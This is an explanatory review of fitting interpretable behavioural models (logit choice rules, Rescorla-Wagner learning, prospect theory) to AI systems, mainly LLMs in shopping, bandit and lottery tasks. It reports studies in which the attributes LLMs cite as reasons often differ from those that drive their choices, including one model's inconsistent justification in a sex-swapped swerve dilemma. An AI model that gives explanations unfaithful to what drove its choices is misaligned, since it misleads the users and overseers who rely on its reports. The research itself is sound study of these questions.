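# Interpretable behavioural models of AI decision-making and their limits

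## What an interpretable behavioural model is and why one is fitted to an AI system

An interpretable behavioural model of an AI system is a rule that predicts what the system will choose. The rule takes in the system's current situation and what has happened to it so far, and returns a probability for each available option. It has only a few parameters, each with a meaning that a person can state in a sentence, such as how fast the system learns from rewards or how much a higher price lowers the chance of a purchase. Researchers estimate the parameters from a record of the system's choices. Economists and psychologists have done the same with human subjects for decades, and most of the models that researchers now apply to AI systems come from their work.

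The rule summarises the system's policy, the full mapping from situations to actions that it follows. In a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, the policy is encoded in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read it directly from them. A behavioural model covers a small part of that policy, namely the choices the system made in a particular environment. The environment includes the tasks, options, prompt wording, rewards and any opponents.

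There are two other common ways to explain a system's choice. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for the representations and circuits behind an output, and anyone can ask a chatbot why it chose as it did. A behavioural model uses neither the network's weights nor the chatbot's explanation.

### Reasons for fitting one

The most practical reason is access. A behavioural model needs inputs and outputs and nothing else, so it works on commercial systems whose weights are secret. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, put the same kind of hotel choice to twelve language models, eight of them through the interface of the company that sells them, and estimated the same set of effects for all twelve. They could then set the results beside earlier research on human travellers. Guest rating and price mattered most, as they do with people. Eco-certification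 came third, higher than it ranks with people, and a visible reply from the management to reviews made no detectable difference. (Several of the twelve, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are well behind today's systems.)

AI agents are usually evaluated by task scores, which leave out much about how the agents behave. In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) use this gap to argue for a behavioural science of AI agents. They borrow the term equifinality for cases in which different behaviour leads to the same outcome. One of their imagined shopping agents recommends highly rated products whether or not they suit the customer, while another works out what the customer wants. If both agents' recommendations end in a purchase, counting purchases does not distinguish them. Formally, a metric M fails to identify a property φ when two policies π_A and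 π_B have M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B). The paper proposes adding a measurement of the agents' actions that differs whenever φ differs.

The shopping agents are invented, but Cherep and colleagues also cite a real case from control engineering. In 2021 Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to two outputs, fully on and fully off. It matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although such control can damage physical hardware. Cherep and colleagues argue that scoring several things at once would not solve the problem, because different strategies can still earn the same scores and nobody can score a property before finding a way to observe it. That seems right as an argument for studying behaviour, but it does not yet favour a model with three parameters over a careful verbal description.

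A small fitted model can be tested because it gives a probability for the agent's next choice, and a run of further choices can show that the probability was off. A verbal description such as "this agent is cautious" is harder to test because it is compatible with almost anything the agent might do next.

An LLM may not accurately report what drove its choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had LLMs choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high level on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, and each was better than its rival on at least one. The LLM also had to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice. The behavioural model was a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of choosing option A equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the differences between A and B on the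 four attributes. Freedman and Toni treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the driver. Across GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a thinking and a non-thinking setting, the regression correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices not used to fit it, but the attribute the LLM named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time.

Near-ties account for some of that gap. The stated and fitted drivers disagreed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter where one attribute was furthest ahead. The disagreement rate for clear-cut decisions is much less worrying than the overall rate, but it is not negligible.

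Self-reports do have some value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues had one LLM predict another's answer to a slightly altered question, first without seeing the other's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to a wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. Asking for an explanation can also change the choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' risky choices closer to those of a textbook rational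 agent.

### From values to choice probabilities

Agents, human or artificial, often choose differently when they face the same options twice. A behavioural model therefore needs a way to get from the values of the options to probabilities. The usual device is the softmax rule, or logit rule:

P(i) = exp(β·v_i) / Σ_j exp(β·v_j)

Here v_i is the value of option i, and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β grows, the agent picks the highest-valued option more often, and almost always when β is very large. With two options, only the difference in value matters, and the rule becomes P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_A − v_B))).

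The softmax formula can be derived from a model of noisy choice. Suppose an agent adds a random error to the value of each option and then takes the option with the highest total. If the errors come from a certain extreme-value family, the agent's choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly. The econometrics text *Multiple Choice* credits this theorem to the economist Daniel McFadden. When each value is a weighted sum of the option's attributes, such as cost, statisticians call the model a conditional logit model. Rodríguez recommends it for choice behaviour in *The Conditional Logit Model*.

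For example, a shopping agent might face 100 pairs of products and pick the better-rated one in 80 of them. If the better-rated product has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, only β remains to be estimated. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the β that makes the observed choices most probable. If the rule gives the better-rated product probability p, this record of choices has probability p^80 × (1 − p)^20. This number is tiny, so statisticians work with its logarithm, 80 ln p + 20 ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.8. The β that yields p = 0.8 is ln 4, about 1.39, and the log-likelihood there is about −50.0. A model in which the agent picks each product with probability 0.5 has a log-likelihood of 100 ln 0.5, about −69.3.

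If the agent had picked the better-rated product all 100 times, the likelihood would have kept rising with β without limit, and the software would have returned whatever upper limit the researcher had set for β. This result, called a boundary estimate, indicates that β is high but doesn't measure its value.

### Measures of fit

McFadden's pseudo-R² compares the two log-likelihoods:

pseudo-R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(guessing) = 1 − 50.0/69.3 ≈ 0.28

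A pseudo-R² of 0 means that the model does no better than guessing, and 1 would mean that it gave every observed choice a probability of 1. The figure looks low for a rule that gets 80% of choices right because it measures neither the share of choices predicted correctly nor the share of variance explained, as R² does in ordinary regression. It also depends on the baseline. In SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics*, the guessing model has an intercept, which already accounts for any general leaning towards, say, the first product on the list. UCLA's *What are pseudo R-squareds?* describes several pseudo-R² formulas, so two papers' figures are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

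All the numbers above come from the same choices that set β, so they overstate how well the model would predict new ones. The standard precaution is to hold back some data for testing. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the common variant, K-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into K parts, fits the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Liang notes that this is not strictly necessary for a model with just a few parameters. The main risk is with flexible algorithms such as neural networks, which can memorise the quirks of their training data.

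Even a held-out score needs a yardstick, because 80% may be close to the best that anyone could do or far short of it. It depends on how much of the agent's behaviour is noise. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define completeness as the share of the achievable improvement that a model delivers:

completeness = (error of a naive baseline − error of the model) / (error of the baseline − lowest achievable error)

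A lookup table that stores the best prediction for each distinct situation provides an estimate of the lowest achievable error without using any theory. This requires many observations of each situation.

In the shopping example, suppose that the better-rated product came first on the list in half of the pairs. The agent picked it 50 times out of 50 when it came first, and 30 times out of 50 when it came second. A table with a separate entry for each order has a log-likelihood of about −33.7. With the negative log-likelihood as the error, the ratings rule is (69.3 − 50.0) / (69.3 − 33.7), or about 54%, complete. If list order is left out of the recorded features, the same rule is 100% complete on the same choices, because no table that contains ratings alone can fit them better. A completeness figure therefore depends on both the set of features and the set of experiments.

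Completeness figures for human behaviour vary widely. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory, a well-known model of choice under risk, was 95% complete for the values that people put on lotteries. The best model they tried of how people make up random sequences was 24% complete. Both figures were calculated using only the best-fitting parameter values. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) offers a stricter measure that covers a distribution of parameter values, so a theory scores lower if many of them fit badly.

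A model can also achieve high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit any data. To measure this flexibility, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generate random hypothetical data sets that satisfy only basic constraints, such as that people prefer more money to less. They fit the model to each data set, divide its remaining error by the error of a naive rule, and average these ratios to get the model's restrictiveness. A score of 0 means that the model can fit any permitted pattern, and a score of 1 means that it does no better than the naive rule on the random data.

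In the ratings example, ignoring list order leaves only one kind of situation, so a data set reduces to the share of picks that went to the better-rated option. If β can take any value, including negative ones, the rule can match every possible share, and its restrictiveness is 0. If β must be zero or more, the rule can match any share above a half, but for shares below a half its closest prediction is a half. Its restrictiveness is then 0.5 if all shares are equally likely. In both cases, the rule could easily fit the 80% share.

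Counting parameters would not have revealed this, and it is misleading for larger models too. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a version of prospect theory with three free parameters fits random lottery data quite well. Liang gives the restrictiveness of a popular version as 0.28 for two-outcome lotteries (the match with the pseudo-R² above is a coincidence), so much of its excellent fit to real valuations may come from its flexibility. By contrast, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, which describes how many steps ahead players reason in a game, fits most random data badly and real human play much better, so its fit to human play is stronger evidence for the model.

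### Ratings or price?

Now suppose that in all 100 pairs the better-rated product was also the cheaper one. A rule that follows price then gives the same probabilities as a rule that follows ratings, with the same β, log-likelihood (−50.0) and pseudo-R² (0.28). Held-out testing can't distinguish the two rules, because the held-out choices come from the same environment and contain the same overlap. The rules also have equal completeness and restrictiveness.

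If a researcher puts both attributes into one model, the same difficulty appears in its parameters. The log-odds of picking the better-rated, cheaper product are the weight on rating plus the weight on low price, and the data fix only the sum, at 1.39. That total could come entirely from rating, entirely from price, or equally from both. The weight on rating could even be 3.00 and the weight on low price −1.61, which would describe an agent that prefers expensive products. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that more than one set of parameter values, or more than one model, fits the data equally well. The researcher can tell these possibilities apart only in a new environment where the better-rated product is more expensive.

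| Weight on rating | Weight on low price | Better-rated picks when it is cheaper | Better-rated picks when it is dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | 50% |
| 3.00 | −1.61 | 80% | 99% |

Separating the effects of different attributes requires a better-designed environment; more data from the first shop would not have helped. Baig and colleagues randomised the rating, price, list position and other attributes of their hotels independently, so they could estimate each effect separately. A top rating raised the chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. List position also affected the language models' recommendations, although their stated reasons did not mention it.

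A model is misspecified when its form omits or distorts something that drives the choices, and an effect like that of list position is easy to omit. The shopping agent that was sensitive to list order is an example. All 20 of its misses occurred in the half of the pairs where the better-rated product came second, but the ratings rule treats them as noise spread evenly over all 100 pairs. The estimate β = 1.39 therefore averages two different patterns and describes neither. On a website that always lists the best-rated product first, the rule would predict that the agent chooses that product 80% of the time, but the agent would choose it every time.

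Every realistic model omits something, and Fudenberg and colleagues remark that most sets of models are at least slightly misspecified. An omission matters if it is large enough to make the model unsuitable for its intended use.

### Does good prediction amount to explanation?

Researchers disagree about how much credit a model should get for predicting well. On the prediction-first view, prediction is itself a central scientific achievement, and a highly predictive model may be more useful than a less accurate theory even if the model's mechanism is opaque. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, accepts this view as long as nobody calls the prediction an explanation. Wang writes about using LLMs to account for human decisions, but the argument does not depend on whether a human or an AI system is choosing.

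A model can use correlations to predict choices without recovering the preferences or rules of thumb that produced them. Loss aversion, attention to striking outcomes, noise or a mixture of these may all fit the same pattern of risky choices. Adding a plausible story does not turn prediction into explanation, because one system could predict the choices and another could write the story without either capturing what produced them. To claim an explanation, a researcher should say which structure the account is meant to capture, name weaker accounts that fit the existing evidence equally well, and find evidence that separates them. If the claim is that losses weigh more than gains, for instance, the researcher can shift the point from which the chooser counts losses and see whether the choices change as predicted. An account that survives this comparison has been shown to hold only for the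 task and population tested.

According to Wang, the strongest opposing view is that a model already counts as an explanation if it predicts accurately and has a psychologically plausible rationale. For AI systems, an arguably better reply starts from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism, which Freedman and Toni draw on. On this view, having a belief consists in stable patterns of outward behaviour, whatever the underlying architecture. If so, once a rule captures a stable pattern of choices, there is no further fact about the system's "real" priorities left to find. This argument requires the pattern to be stable, and Freedman and Toni claim only weak, local stability because their LLMs' answers shifted somewhat with the order and sampling of the prompts.

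They also ran a test of roughly the kind that Wang asks for, using 314 held-out cases in which the LLM named a different attribute from the one the regression picked out. Deleting the regression's attribute from the prompt changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while deleting the LLM's own attribute changed it in 36.0%. The regression's attribute therefore affected the choice more often than the self-reported one did, which is evidence about causes as well as fit. The test doesn't show how the network weighs attributes internally, and in about four in ten cases the choice stayed the same without the regression's attribute.

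Economists also want a model to carry over to new domains, which they now measure directly with transfer error, the error of a model fitted in one domain and tested in another. Liang argues that moderate accuracy in many domains can be worth more than high accuracy in a single domain. In the shopping example, either rule is good enough for forecasting sales in the shop where the data came from. But a seller who wants to predict what happens after raising the price of the best-rated product needs to know which rule the agent follows, and it is impossible to tell from the original 100 choices.

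## Reward-learning models of language models in bandit tasks

The shopping agent in the examples above had fixed preferences, so the order of its 100 choices did not matter. Many agents have to learn from experience which option is better, so a model of one needs a rule for learning as well as a rule for choosing. Psychologists usually study this kind of learning with bandit tasks, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The player chooses among several machines, or arms, over many rounds without knowing how well each one pays. In most versions, it sees only the payout of the arm it chose. In each round, it can exploit the arm that has paid best so far or explore another that may be better.

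To run the task on an LLM, researchers describe the machines in text, add the results of earlier rounds to the prompt and ask for the next choice. The LLM's weights don't change during the task, so anything it learns comes from the prompt.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The standard learning rule comes from a theory of Pavlovian conditioning that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

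V ← V + A(r − V)

V is the agent's current estimate of an arm's value, r is the reward it just received from that arm, and A is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. If A is 0.2, V starts at 0, and wins count as 1 and losses as 0, then a win raises V to 0.2, a loss lowers it to 0.16, and a second win raises it to 0.328. V is a weighted average of past rewards, with recent rewards counting most. The values of arms the agent did not choose stay the same.

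The softmax rule then turns the values into choice probabilities, so the model has two parameters, A and the inverse temperature β. After a first win, the winning arm leads by A, and the log-odds of choosing it again are β × A. An agent that learns fast but chooses more randomly can therefore be as likely to repeat the winning choice as one that learns slowly but chooses less randomly, and only later choices can distinguish them.

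### Early fits, 2024

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran 35 LLMs of the GPT-4 and Llama-2 generation through seven psychology experiments, several of them bandit tasks. On the horizon task, one of these, nearly all the well-known LLMs scored better than people while exploring very little. In another, fitted learning rates showed a strong optimism bias in almost all of them, meaning that they learned more from better-than-expected results than from worse-than-expected ones.

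Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, examined what LLMs learn about the options in bandit tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a preview version of GPT-4, Llama-2-70b-chat and Mixtral-8x7b on five tasks. In one, the machines came in fixed pairs with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36, and the LLM saw both machines' payouts after each choice. A transfer test then offered every possible pairing without feedback. An agent that had learned only which machine usually pays more than its partner would wrongly prefer the $18 machine to the $33 one, because in training the $18 machine usually paid more than its partner and the $33 machine usually paid less.

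Hayes and colleagues replaced the reward r in the learning rule with a mixture, (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value. The absolute part scales a payout by the full range of payouts seen so far, and the relative part scales it by the payouts of that round alone. The average ω was 0.13 when the prompt only listed the payouts and 0.26 when it also stated which machine had paid more. Adding those comparisons raised the share of correct choices in training from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1% to 73.4%. Both changes are in the direction that a higher ω implies.

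The behavioural model also had some support from inside a network, which is rare for such models. In Gemma-7b, a small LLM that had not been fine-tuned, the comparisons raised the share of final-layer units that tracked relative value from 3% to 72% and lowered the share that tracked absolute value from 19% to 2%.

In the same study, the average estimated β in training was about 20, for values on a scale from 0 to 1. The LLMs favoured whichever machine the prompt listed first by 1.18 in log-odds, which means they would choose it 76% of the time when the values were equal. They also learned about three times faster from outcomes that confirmed their previous choice than from outcomes that contradicted it (learning rates of 0.48 and 0.17 with the plain prompt). An agent with these learning rates tends to repeat its choices, because losses only slightly lower the value of the machine it already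 favours.

### Two planets, one hundred rounds

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, March 2026) fitted the plain two-parameter model to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Newer systems have since overtaken all three. The prompt cast the LLM as a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y, where it would find either 100 gold coins or nothing. In one environment, each planet paid out with probability 0.25. In the other, X paid out with probability 0.75 and Y with 0.25. Each LLM played 200 runs of 100 trials in every condition.

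The conditions also varied two settings that control how an LLM samples its output. The sampling temperature sets how randomly the LLM picks each word, and top-p discards the least likely words before the pick. (The sampling temperature is different from the inverse temperature, which researchers estimate from the LLM's choices.) The four combinations ranged from "strict", with a temperature of 0 and top-p of 0.5, to "exploratory", with a temperature of 2 and top-p of 1.

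When the two planets are equally rewarding, there is nothing to learn, and people split their choices about evenly. The LLMs almost always began with X and then mostly stuck to one planet. Under strict sampling, DeepSeek chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of its runs, Gemini-2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After a loss, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9% of the time. Averaging across runs can hide this. In one of the middle settings, DeepSeek's choices were split exactly evenly between X and Y because runs that stuck to one planet balanced runs that stuck to the other.

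When X was the better option, the same persistence helped. Under strict sampling, the three LLMs chose X in 95% to 98% of trials, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 74.2 wins out of 100, where always choosing X would give about 75. Under exploratory sampling, Gemini-2.5 averaged 50.1 wins. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, which they scored as losses, but these made up only about 2% of trials and could directly account for about two lost wins. Gemini-2.5 lost far more by choosing X only 65% of the time.

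Wang and colleagues fitted the model hierarchically, so each run has its own A and β, drawn from a distribution shared by all runs in the same condition. They restricted β to between 0 and 5 to keep it interpretable. The typical learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. The typical β was at least 4.998 in every equal-planet condition and at least 4.986 in every unequal-planet condition except Gemini-2.5 under exploratory sampling, where it was 0.93.

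### What a β of 5 allows

These are boundary estimates. In their results, Wang and colleagues interpret the ceiling as evidence that the LLMs' policies are excessively deterministic, not as a distortion caused by the limit on β. Slow learning combined with highly deterministic choice would then explain how a few early wins produce a lasting preference. Later in the paper, they are more cautious and suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices, a component for lapses and format errors, or a policy that takes uncertainty into account, which could show whether the ceiling reflects determinism or misspecification. The paper reports no held-out score and no comparison with a rival model.

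Simple arithmetic can test the first reading. The calculations in this subsection are not from the paper, and they depend on how Wang and colleagues coded a win, which the paper does not state outright. Its totals of about 25 rewards per 100 trials, and its reward of 0 for an invalid answer, suggest that a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. The estimates of β near the upper limit of 5 also suggest this. If a win had counted as 100, even a β far below 5 would have made the choices practically certain, and nothing would have pushed the estimates up to that limit.

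Take an agent that has only ever visited X, with equal planets, and has learned X's true value of 0.25. Y still has its starting value of 0. With β at its cap, the probability of choosing X again is

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)) ≈ 78%.

If X is worth 0.75, the same formula gives 98%. Leaving Y at 0 favours repetition, because values can't go below 0 and any win on Y would narrow the gap.

In the equal-planet environment, the fitted model predicts a switch in about 22% of trials, and slightly more often after a loss, since a loss lowers X's value. The observed rates after a loss were 3% and 9%, so despite its "very deterministic" β, the model predicts much more switching than the LLMs showed. Its predictions are closer in the unequal-planet environment, at roughly 4% to 8% after a loss, compared with observed rates of 1% to 2% for Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek and 10% for GPT-4.1.

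A missing habit term might explain the gap. Psychologists call the tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its reward "perseveration", and a model can include it as a fixed bonus for the arm chosen last. At the cap, the values contribute 1.25 to the log-odds of staying with X. Adding a habit bonus of 1.1 would lower switching to 9%, and a bonus of 2.2 would lower it to 3%.

But a higher limit on β would also explain these rates. With a value gap of 0.25 and no habit, a β between about 9 and 14 produces them, and Hayes and colleagues had estimated a β of around 20 on a comparable scale. The calculation therefore shows that the capped model fits the equal-planet choices badly, not that the LLMs have a habit.

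The two explanations make different predictions about the trials before the first win. Until then both planets have a value of 0, so a model without a habit term predicts a 50% chance of switching however large β is, while a model with one predicts repetition from the second trial on. The published averages can't show which is right, because with a win probability of 0.25, only about three of the some 75 losses in a typical run come before the first win. If an LLM switched after half of those three, its overall rate of switching after losses would rise by only two percentage points, which is compatible with the observed 3%. Testing the explanations would require checking the opening trials of each run in the data, which Wang and colleagues have made public.

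On the first trial, the model gives each planet a 50% chance of being chosen, but the LLMs almost always chose X. Adding the bonus for the first-listed option that Hayes and colleagues used would correct this.

None of this affects the finding that the LLMs were rigid, because that finding comes from counting their choices and doesn't depend on a model. The fitted β was supposed to explain why they were rigid, but that question remains open.

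### When the better option changes

The same three researchers soon found evidence that β can absorb whatever a model leaves out. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, published in April, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a task in which the better of two planets changes during the game. The planets' win probabilities were 0.8/0.2, 0.5/0.5 or 0.2/0.8. They changed once the LLM had chosen the target planet in seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials at the latest. The three pairs of probabilities came in a fixed cycle in one condition and in random order in the other.

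All three LLMs stayed with a planet after a win more than 93% of the time. After a loss, DeepSeek-V3.2 switched about 4% of the time and the other two switched 21% to 24% of the time, while people in an earlier experiment switched about half the time. These differences barely showed in total wins. In the random condition, Gemini-3-Flash won 136 of 250 trials and people won 137, even though Gemini-3-Flash kept choosing the previously better planet for about ten trials after a reversal, compared with about three for people.

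The April study fitted two models. The first extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule with separate learning rates for wins and losses. The second adds counterfactual updating, so when one planet wins, the agent also lowers its estimate of the other, as if that planet would have lost. A parameter κ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the counterfactual update.

| LLM and condition | β, first model | β with counterfactual updating |
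|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed cycle | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed cycle | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed cycle | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 7.0 | 3.8 |

The extra update drives the two values apart, so a smaller β is enough to produce the same persistence. DeepSeek-V3.2 appears to choose far more strictly when the changes are random in the first model, but this difference disappears in the second. Its learning rate for wins in the random condition also changes, from 0.14 in the first model to 0.52 in the second, while its learning rate for losses is close to zero in both (0.03 and 0.02). It is therefore much safer to conclude that DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly learns from losses than to conclude anything about how strictly it chooses.

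Wang and colleagues draw a similar lesson. They describe β as a construct that captures whatever makes choices consistent once the model has accounted for learning, which may include habits of repetition. They didn't fit a habit term in April either, so they haven't established which factors contribute to β.

Such doubts also apply to models of people. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) combined neural networks with cognitive models of people's choices. Their results call into question the assumption that a few gradually updated values can summarise a person's past rewards.

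### Separating noise, curiosity and habit

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, did include a habit term, along with one for curiosity. Their model begins with a different learner. For each arm it keeps an estimated value Q and an uncertainty S, and the learning rate after each reward depends on S:

learning rate = S² / (S² + variance of the reward noise)

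In their simpler task, S starts at 10 and the noise variance is 10. The first payout from an arm therefore gets a learning rate of 100/110, or 0.91, the second 0.48 and the third 0.32. The agent takes the first result almost at face value and gives later ones less and less weight. The softmax rule then operates on

Q + φ × S + ρ × (1 if the agent chose this arm last time, otherwise 0).

Three parameters describe the agent's choices. A low β means random exploration, in which the agent strays from the best arm unsystematically. A positive φ means directed exploration, in which the agent seeks out the arms it knows least about. A positive ρ means perseveration, a habit of repeating earlier choices. Both φ and ρ are in units of reward, so perseveration changes the log-odds of a choice by β × ρ. The size of β also depends on the reward scale. Payouts in these tasks run to tens of points, so an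 agent with a β of 0.4 already favours the best arm fairly strictly, and comparing that value with Wang and colleagues' β of 5 would be meaningless.

*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) proves that in a symmetric bandit task, a learner that updates a full probability distribution makes exactly the same decisions as a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a suitably changing learning rate. Choices from that task therefore can't distinguish the two learners, no matter how many are collected.

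Zhang and colleagues used two environments. In the stable one, the agent played ten-round games with two arms whose average payouts stayed fixed. In the changing one, it played 300 rounds with four arms whose average payouts drifted. The researchers compared the LLMs with people from earlier experiments, 45 on the first task and 31 on the second. The older LLMs (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-V3) either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. For o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash, which have built-in reasoning, the researchers varied the amount of reasoning.

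They tested the fit on runs left out of the estimation. In the stable task, the benefit of the extra terms varied greatly between models. For DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, adding φ and ρ raised the typical probability given to the actual choice from 70% to 82%. For GPT-4o-mini answering directly, it stayed at 68%. Some LLMs evidently do something that a plain value-following rule misses, while others either don't or do something that these two terms can't capture.

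| Agent | β, φ, ρ in the stable task | β, φ, ρ in the changing task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 0.27, −0.22, 0.52 | 0.14, −4.42, −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.32, 2.55, 2.02 | 0.09, −3.46, 0.82 |
| o3-mini, little reasoning | 0.38, 1.20, 3.91 | 0.07, −6.56, 12.08 |
| o3-mini, much reasoning | 0.42, 2.56, 4.64 | 0.10, −4.19, −3.69 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, no reasoning | 0.15, 0.36, 2.41 | 0.10, −4.19, 4.64 |
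| Gemini-2.5-flash, reasoning | 0.45, 1.10, 0.24 | 0.11, −2.93, −2.06 |
| People | 0.44, 1.08, 1.08 | 0.17, 0.88, 5.45 |

In the stable task, reasoning raised both β and φ for every LLM tested with and without it, and Gemini-2.5-flash's values with reasoning were close to people's. In the changing task, φ was positive for people but negative for every LLM, with or without reasoning.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on perseveration. It raised ρ for DeepSeek-V3 and lowered it for Gemini-2.5-flash, and in the changing task it took o3-mini from a strong tendency to repeat to a tendency to switch. These estimates bear on the ceiling in the planet task. For o3-mini with much reasoning, the habit adds 0.42 × 4.64, or about 1.9 in log-odds, which is within the range that would explain the missing persistence there. For GPT-4o-mini answering directly, the figure is only about 0.1. LLMs can therefore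 have a habit strong enough to explain the missing persistence, but it would have to be fitted for DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 or Gemini-2.5 in a different task, not assumed.

The two groups of researchers also describe LLMs in nearly opposite terms. Wang and colleagues found them rigid, while Zhang and colleagues found that those without reasoning explore more randomly than people. The two groups tested different LLMs in different environments. Rigidity is easy to see with two equally poor planets, because neither is worth preferring. In the ten-round games, one arm was usually better by a wide margin, so repeating a choice and following value mostly led to the same arm. Both groups found that sampling temperature made little systematic difference, apart from Gemini-2.5 at the exploratory setting.

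### Scores and known algorithms

The parameters have no simple relation to performance. Zhang and colleagues measured regret, the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. In the changing task, Gemini-2.0-flash had a regret of 1,504 points when thinking out loud, close to people's 1,509, although its φ was −2.76 and theirs was 0.88. In the stable task, thinking out loud raised DeepSeek-V3's regret from 10.9 to 16.6 points. Ten rounds are probably too few for the extra exploration to make up for the reward it loses.

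Zhang and colleagues also fitted their model to standard bandit algorithms whose rules they knew, a check that more studies of this kind should copy. One of these algorithms, ε-greedy, picks the arm with the highest average payout so far, except that with probability ε it picks at random. It has no habit, yet its fitted ρ was 9.5 in 300-round stable games with ε at 0.1, because the arm with the highest average usually stays the same from one round to the next. A positive ρ is therefore weak evidence of a habit in any agent. The fitted β, however, fell steadily as ε rose from 0 to 0.9, as it should.

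The other revealing case is the upper confidence bound algorithm, which is designed for directed exploration and adds a bonus for arms it has tried less often. Its fitted φ was 1.40 in the stable task, as expected, but −9.98 in the changing task, lower than for most of the LLMs.

A likely reason is that the algorithm treats rewards as fixed, so it rarely revisits an arm that once gave a low reward. The fitted model assumes a learner that knows exactly how the rewards drift and so becomes less certain about a neglected arm with every round. Under that assumption, ignoring the arm looks like a dislike of uncertainty. The same thing may have happened with the LLMs, because their prompt described "uncertain rewards over time" but didn't explain the drift. Their negative φ shows that they neglected arms worth revisiting, but not whether they were avoiding uncertainty or had failed to detect that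 the rewards were changing.

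## Prospect theory and language models' choices between lotteries

In a bandit task, an LLM has to work out how good each option is from past payouts. A lottery question states the prizes and their probabilities, so researchers can study how the LLM trades one off against the other. Economists have two standard models of this trade-off, expected utility and prospect theory. Researchers have tried both on LLMs, with conflicting results.

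### From expected utility to prospect theory

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, values a lottery by its average utility:

EU = Σ p_i · u(x_i)

Here p_i is the probability of prize x_i, and u converts money into utility. If u(x) = √x, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain $25. An agent with this utility function is risk-averse, because it would choose a certain $30 over this lottery, which pays $50 on average. If u is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral and picks the lottery with the highest average payout.

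People's choices depart from expected utility in systematic ways, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to account for them. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used this value function (they are not the group behind the planet experiments):

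v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

A σ below 1 means each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2, losing $10 lowers value twice as much as winning $10 raises it.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The weights equal the probabilities when γ = 1. When γ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

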